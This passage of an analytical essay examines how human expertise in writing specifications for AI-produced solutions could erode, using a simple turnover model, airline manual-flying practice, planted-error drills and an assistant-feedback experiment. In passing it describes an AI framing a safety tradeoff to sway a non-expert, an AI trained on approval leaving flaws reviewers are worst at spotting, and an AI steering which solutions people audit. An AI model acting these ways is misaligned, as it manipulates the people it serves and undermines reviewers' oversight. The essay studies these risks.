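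Often a person only has to answer a simple question. Someone who couldn't write the formula for the list task could still say whether the answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 should be 1 or −1. Someone who had never heard of buckling could say that the steel rod must stay straight. In Claude's audit, 73 of 142 recorded differences between specifications of the same task concerned the edges of the allowed inputs, such as what a program should do with an empty list. These were usually choices rather than mistakes, and many users could make them if asked.

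A machine could find such questions by writing many candidate specifications and looking for cases where they disagree. If each yes-or-no answer eliminated half of the candidates, five answers would be enough to choose among 30. But the right specification has to be one of them. If a model gets it right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts is right is

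$$1-(1-p)^{30}.$$

Dai and colleagues estimated $p$ at 0.17 for the list task, which makes this chance more than 99%. If $p$ were 0.01, the chance would be 26%. If the model never thinks of the missing condition, all its candidates will omit it, and no disagreement between them will reveal the gap. Questions therefore help most with distinctions the model already considers, and least with the omissions that people would most need an expert to notice.

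Some of a machine's questions are also hard to answer without knowing the subject. For Erdős problem 124, one might be whether $d^0$ counts as a power of $d$. A newcomer would probably say yes, because it does in ordinary arithmetic, but that makes the problem easy. A better machine would explain this and show her the short proof, which Lean could confirm. She could then choose the harder version without already knowing why excluding $d^0$ mattered.

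Some consequences are harder to confirm. Suppose a machine asks whether a power grid may briefly let its voltage fall below a limit, and says this would not affect hospitals. A resident can say how much she cares about hospitals, but she needs an engineer to judge whether the lower voltage would affect them. If she accepts the machine's explanation, she is trusting its honesty and competence, and check-based safety was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The way the machine asks the question may also influence her. She may be more willing to relax the limit if the machine calls it "conservative" than if it lists the equipment that would fail.

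Engineers could reduce this dependence by having a different machine try to refute the explanation, or by testing a sample of such claims. The people who judge these disputes would still need some knowledge of the subject, though perhaps less than the author of a specification needs, because it is usually easier to follow an objection than to think of it.

A person may also have much less to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds the definitions that can change what a chosen theorem means. The tool ignores everything that appears only in the proof, because Lean checks that part. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced the number of items to read from 227 to 14. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% across three projects made up mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project with many definitions of its own. A specification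 for a power grid or a hospital would probably resemble the cryptography project, because it would have to define the equipment, the people and the kinds of harm. The tool also assumes that Lean's standard mathematical library is correct, and there is no comparable library of definitions for harm.

Some experts expect that people will need both AI tools and their own skill. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about AI and software engineering, where participants called for AI systems that question users to bring out their unstated assumptions. They also recommended more training in requirements and specifications, and warned that less experienced developers may become dependent on AI and lose skill. These are the participants' opinions, and the report does not measure how well people specify a system with such help.

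Researchers could test whether a machine's questions make up for missing expertise by giving experts and newcomers requests that leave out important conditions. Some newcomers would write specifications alone, and others would answer the machine's questions. If the second group omitted no more conditions than the experts did, there would be much less reason to worry about lost expertise for that kind of task. A fair test would include conditions that the machine was unlikely to know about, and some sessions in which it gave confident but wrong explanations.

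New kinds of solution would be the hardest case. Nobody ordering Thompson's evolved circuit would have had a similar circuit to use as a test, and a model trained on conventional electronics might not have identified temperature as a relevant condition either. But the system that finds a solution may be able to work out what that solution depends on, by simulating a circuit under different conditions or removing assumptions from a proof. It could then list those conditions so that its users could judge whether they will hold. If such lists were complete, people could lose much of their own understanding and still be fairly safe. Someone or something other than the system that wrote a list would have to check that it was complete.

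## How fast expertise could be lost and how much practice would keep it

Nobody has measured how quickly specification writers would lose their expertise if they stopped understanding solutions. The model below only illustrates how the speed of the loss depends on staff turnover, forgetting and training, using numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A profession in one equation

Let $E$ be the share of specification writers who have expertise. Each year, a fraction $r$ of all writers leave and newcomers take their places. The number $u$, from 0 to 1, is the strength of the training people get from solutions they understand. A fraction $u$ of newcomers become experts, and existing experts lose their skill at a yearly rate of $d(1-u)$, so $d$ is the rate for experts who get no practice at all. Then

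$$\frac{dE}{dt} = r(u-E) - d(1-u)E.$$

Suppose that everybody is an expert at the start and that $r = d = 0.05$. This means that a writer stays for 20 years on average, and that an expert without practice has roughly a 5% chance of losing the skill each year. If people stop studying solutions altogether, $u = 0$ and

$$E = e^{-(r+d)t} = e^{-0.1t}.$$

Expertise then halves in about 7 years and falls to 5% in 30. If experts never forgot anything ($d = 0$), retirement alone would halve it in about 14 years.

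Other plausible assumptions give very different rates of loss. If writers stay for 40 years on average, expertise halves in about 9 years with forgetting and 28 without. If they stay for 20 years but forget four times as fast ($d = 0.2$), expertise halves in less than 3 years. The studies of accountants and colonoscopists do not establish the value of $d$.

The model also assumes much of what the argument needs to prove. Setting $u$ to 0 assumes that people learn nothing useful from textbooks, failures or writing specifications. The model can show how much damage would follow from that assumption, but it is not evidence for it.

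### Why pass rates would not reveal the loss

Suppose that 10% of draft specifications are flawed and that one randomly chosen colleague reviews each draft. An expert catches 80% of flaws and anyone else catches 30%. The share of specifications with an undetected flaw is then

$$0.1\,\big[0.2E + 0.7(1-E)\big] = 0.07 - 0.05E.$$

This is 2.0% when everyone is an expert and 4.5% when half are. It reaches 6.7% when $E$ is about 0.05, so more than three times as many flawed specifications get through as when everyone is an expert. But every output that people accept still passes its check, because the checker compares it only with the written specification. The share of the machine's attempts that pass might even rise, because a specification that omits a condition is often easier to satisfy, as the one for the steel rod was.

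Counting reviewers' objections would also be misleading, because reviewers would find flaws in 8% of drafts at the start but only 3.3% at the end. A manager could easily make the same mistake as AccComp's manager and conclude that the drafts had improved.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that people without expertise write drafts as well as experts. In the tests of temporal logic, students made about 1.7 times as many errors as researchers when writing formulas. If the same ratio held for drafts, the share with undetected flaws would reach about 11%.

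Accidents would eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps not for years. Suppose an organisation writes 1,000 specifications a year and one undetected flaw in ten causes visible harm within a year. It would begin with about two incidents a year and have four or five a year after seven years. Even with no loss of expertise, about one year in seven would have four or more incidents by chance, so a single bad year would be weak evidence of decline.

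### Is studying one solution in ten enough?

If the amount of training stays constant, expertise settles at

$$E^* = \frac{ru}{r+d(1-u)}.$$

Whether a sample of solutions is enough depends on how $u$ varies with $s$, the share of solutions that people study closely enough to understand. Training might grow in proportion to $s$, or the first few solutions might teach most of what there is to learn, for example if $u = s/(s+0.05)$. The table gives the level at which expertise settles in each case, with $r = d = 0.05$.

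| Share of solutions studied | Expertise, if training is proportional | Undetected flaws | Expertise, if the first few teach most | Undetected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 0.33 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6.7% | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 6.3% | 0.71 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 5.3% | 0.83 | 2.8% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 0.91 | 2.5% |

If people learn in proportion to the number of solutions they study, studying one in ten is hardly better than studying none. If they learn most from the first few, studying one in ten preserves half of the expertise, but more than twice as many flaws would still go undetected as at the start. To keep $E$ at 0.8, people would have to study 40% of solutions in this more favourable case and 89% in the proportional case. The decline could also be slow enough to look like success. In the favourable case, studying one in ten would leave 76% of writers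 expert after ten years, but that share would still be falling towards 50%.

Nobody has measured this curve for specification writing. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning newcomers to study none, 5%, 10%, half or all of the solutions to their own specifications for a year or two. They would then remove an important condition from each of several new specifications and have the newcomers review them. If newcomers counted as experts when they reached a score that most current experts reach, about 2 of every 20 who studied 10% of solutions would become experts under the proportional curve and about 13 under the other curve, so even a small experiment could distinguish the two. To estimate $d$, researchers would also need to retest existing experts every year after those experts stopped studying solutions.

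The experiment should vary the number of solutions people study as well as the share, because the share may be the wrong measure. If AI lets an engineer order ten times as many designs, she can study one in ten and still study as many as before. But if she orders only ten a year, studying one in ten means studying one design a year.

The model also ignores teachers. Suppose a newcomer can learn only with an expert's help, and her chance of getting it equals $E$. The equation becomes

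$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -(r+d)(1-u)E,$$

and expertise eventually disappears unless $u = 1$. In the favourable case with one solution in ten, where $u = 2/3$, it would halve every 21 years instead of settling at 0.5. This is probably too pessimistic, since one expert can teach many people, but it is a reason to reserve some experts' time for teaching. *AI as Teammate* proposes something similar for doctors, with certain tasks that trainees would always learn from a human expert and not from AI. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it.

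### What airlines do about hand flying

Airlines have worried about skills fading from disuse for longer than most employers, because pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions permit, sometimes for an entire flight. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported the figure. It repeated this advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022). So for flying too, the regulator knew of no measurements that could justify a particular amount of practice.

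American rules require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. But the FAA noted that pilots know many of these exercises in advance, so their results may not reflect their skill in other situations. It suggested adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance from the instruments or air traffic control. It also reported that manual-flying errors during abnormal events often involve poor thinking as well as poor handling. Specification writers who practised the same few exercises every year might likewise get better only at those exercises.

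European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual practice but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it on commercial flights. None of this advice is mandatory, and the agency found that European airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation except at takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

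The evidence that practice matters is fairly good, at least for handling the aircraft. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The test also measured fine control, not the thinking that the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues found harder. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites a survey of 5,650 people that also indicated pilots can lose these skills without regular practice. The survey did not measure how much practice they need.

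Even where airlines allow practice, pilots may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a training consultancy's survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said pilots were afraid of triggering alerts in the systems that monitor their flights, and that less experienced pilots practised least. About 30% admitted they knew little about how well their own pilots flew by hand. An employer who wants people to practise may therefore have to ensure that mistakes during practice do not count against them.

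Specification writers could practise by solving some problems without AI and then writing specifications for similar ones. If each member of a team of 20 spent half a day a week on this, it would take as much time as two full-time people work. The practice would be safer than hand flying is for pilots, since nobody would have to use the results. But the problems that people can solve might become less and less like the ones the AI solves.

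### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports have long tested security screeners by using software to add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out soon afterwards whether they spotted the weapon. Reviewers of specifications could have similar drills, in which somebody removes a condition from a correct specification, or changes what the condition means, and checks which reviewers notice.

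Drills would also help because people tend to miss things they rarely see, even when they haven't forgotten how to recognize them. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, making people slow down did not improve their accuracy, but short periods with many targets and immediate feedback did. The capture-the-flag participants who spent longer checking rules also gained little. However, searching images requires less reasoning than reviewing specifications, so feedback might help reviewers less.

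Drills would also measure the share of flaws that reviewers catch, which pass rates hide, because the organisers know how many errors there are to find. In the model, the average reviewer catches 80% of flaws at the start and 55% when half of the expertise has gone. Comparing two rounds of about 55 planted errors each would give an 80% chance of detecting this drop, if a different randomly chosen reviewer judged each error. For the same chance of detecting a drop to 70%, which would happen after just over two years, each round would need about 290 errors. A large profession could manage this, but a small company might have to share its drills with others.

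Organisers would need to plant omissions as well as mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but people also overlooked missing conditions in the Navier–Stokes statements and at AccComp.

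It may also help to give each reviewer something specific to look for. One reviewer could look only for missing starting conditions, for example, and another for ways to obey the specification while causing harm. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995) reports an experiment in which people who searched requirements documents using a procedure aimed at a particular kind of fault found more faults than those who used a general checklist or no system.

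Drills based on past failures will still leave gaps. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator deliberately recreated failures to see whether his tests would catch them, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project's checks came from its own incidents and from adversarial reviews. The researchers compared them with 84 items from four outside lists, mostly compiled by security specialists, and found that the checks covered 69. The other 15 were known outside the project, but nobody on the project had yet thought to test for them.

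Future errors may also differ from any that people would think to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems may make "alien" mistakes, unlike human ones, and that training on human approval favours outputs that look right to human judges. If an AI system that drafts specifications is trained on reviewers' approval, its remaining flaws may be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. Organisers could add new AI errors to the drills, but only after somebody had found them.

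### Studying a sample of solutions

Suppose 50 people each write 20 specifications a year and study two of the resulting solutions. If it takes three days to understand a solution, each person spends six days a year studying, or about 3% of her working time. If it takes a month, she spends 40 working days, or almost a fifth. A few specialists could do all the studying in less total time, but then most specification writers would get little training.

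How people choose the sample matters too. If ten of the team's 1,000 solutions are of a new kind, a random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is, the chance is 10%. It would be better to study the first few solutions of every new kind and choose the rest at random. People should make these choices themselves, because the machine might steer them towards solutions that are easy to explain.

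Writers would probably learn more if they tried to predict what a solution depends on before reading the explanation. The engineer could be told that the machine had chosen a hollow tube and asked what might go wrong with it. If she thinks of the wall wrinkling, she has practised noticing a missing requirement. If she doesn't, the explanation fills a specific gap in her knowledge. Predicting first demands more of her than just having explanations available, which was not enough at AccComp.

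### An assistant that reports on how people use it

Employers could also change the AI assistants themselves. Withholding answers, as the guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment did, seems to protect learning but has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this discouraged weaker learners and made them more reliant on the system, and a study suggesting that students may get around such limits. The paper also tests a way to reduce reliance without withholding answers.

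In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems with an AI assistant, then solved six more without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer whenever somebody explicitly asked for one. After each problem, some participants saw short feedback that described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice in later problems. Others earned points with no cash value for each correct answer: 10 if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for a full answer.

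| Group | People | Problems on which they requested the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). It seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of requesting one full answer after another. After requesting one, people requested the next 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The points made people use the assistant less overall but had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

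This is encouraging but weak evidence. Maier and colleagues had planned to test only for an improvement, and by that test both effects of feedback were statistically significant. The usual 95% interval for test performance runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, meaning no effect. People who received feedback also did no better than those who had no AI. People who had AI but neither intervention scored only slightly lower than those without AI, so the experiment found little harm from AI for feedback to prevent.

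One reason may be that participants knew from the start that they would take a test without AI, whereas participants in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues lost the AI without warning. If this explains the difference, announcing regular unaided tests could be an easy way to keep people practising. But Maier and colleagues tested everyone immediately after a short session, and most adults learnt fractions at school, so the results cannot show whether feedback would preserve a professional skill for years.

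### When no explanation is possible

Studying a sample of solutions helps only if people can follow them. The model can represent this as a limit on $s$. If people could follow only one solution in twenty, $s$ could not exceed 0.05, and expertise would settle at 0.33 in the favourable case even if they studied every solution they could follow. The real figure would probably be lower, because the solutions they could follow would tend to resemble ones they already understood.

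An assistant that gives hints would fail for these solutions too, though it could still help people with problems that have simpler ones. Telling somebody how often she asks for the answer would also be of little use if she couldn't realistically find it herself.

People could still practice manually and review specifications with planted errors, because neither requires anyone to understand the machine's solution. Both could keep people alert and preserve what they already know. But nobody can plant an error by removing a condition that nobody knows is needed. Before engineers understood wrinkling, a drill could have tested whether reviewers noticed a missing limit on stress or buckling, but not on wrinkling.

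People could still experiment on the solution, as Geoffrion did with his warehouse model and Thompson with his evolved circuit. Experiments can reveal some of the assumptions a solution depends on and some of the conditions under which it fails, even if nobody knows why it works. These are the easiest parts of understanding for specification writers to turn into new requirements. But experiments take time, and some failures would be too dangerous or too slow to test. Experiments would also reveal only the effects of conditions that a person or another machine had varied.
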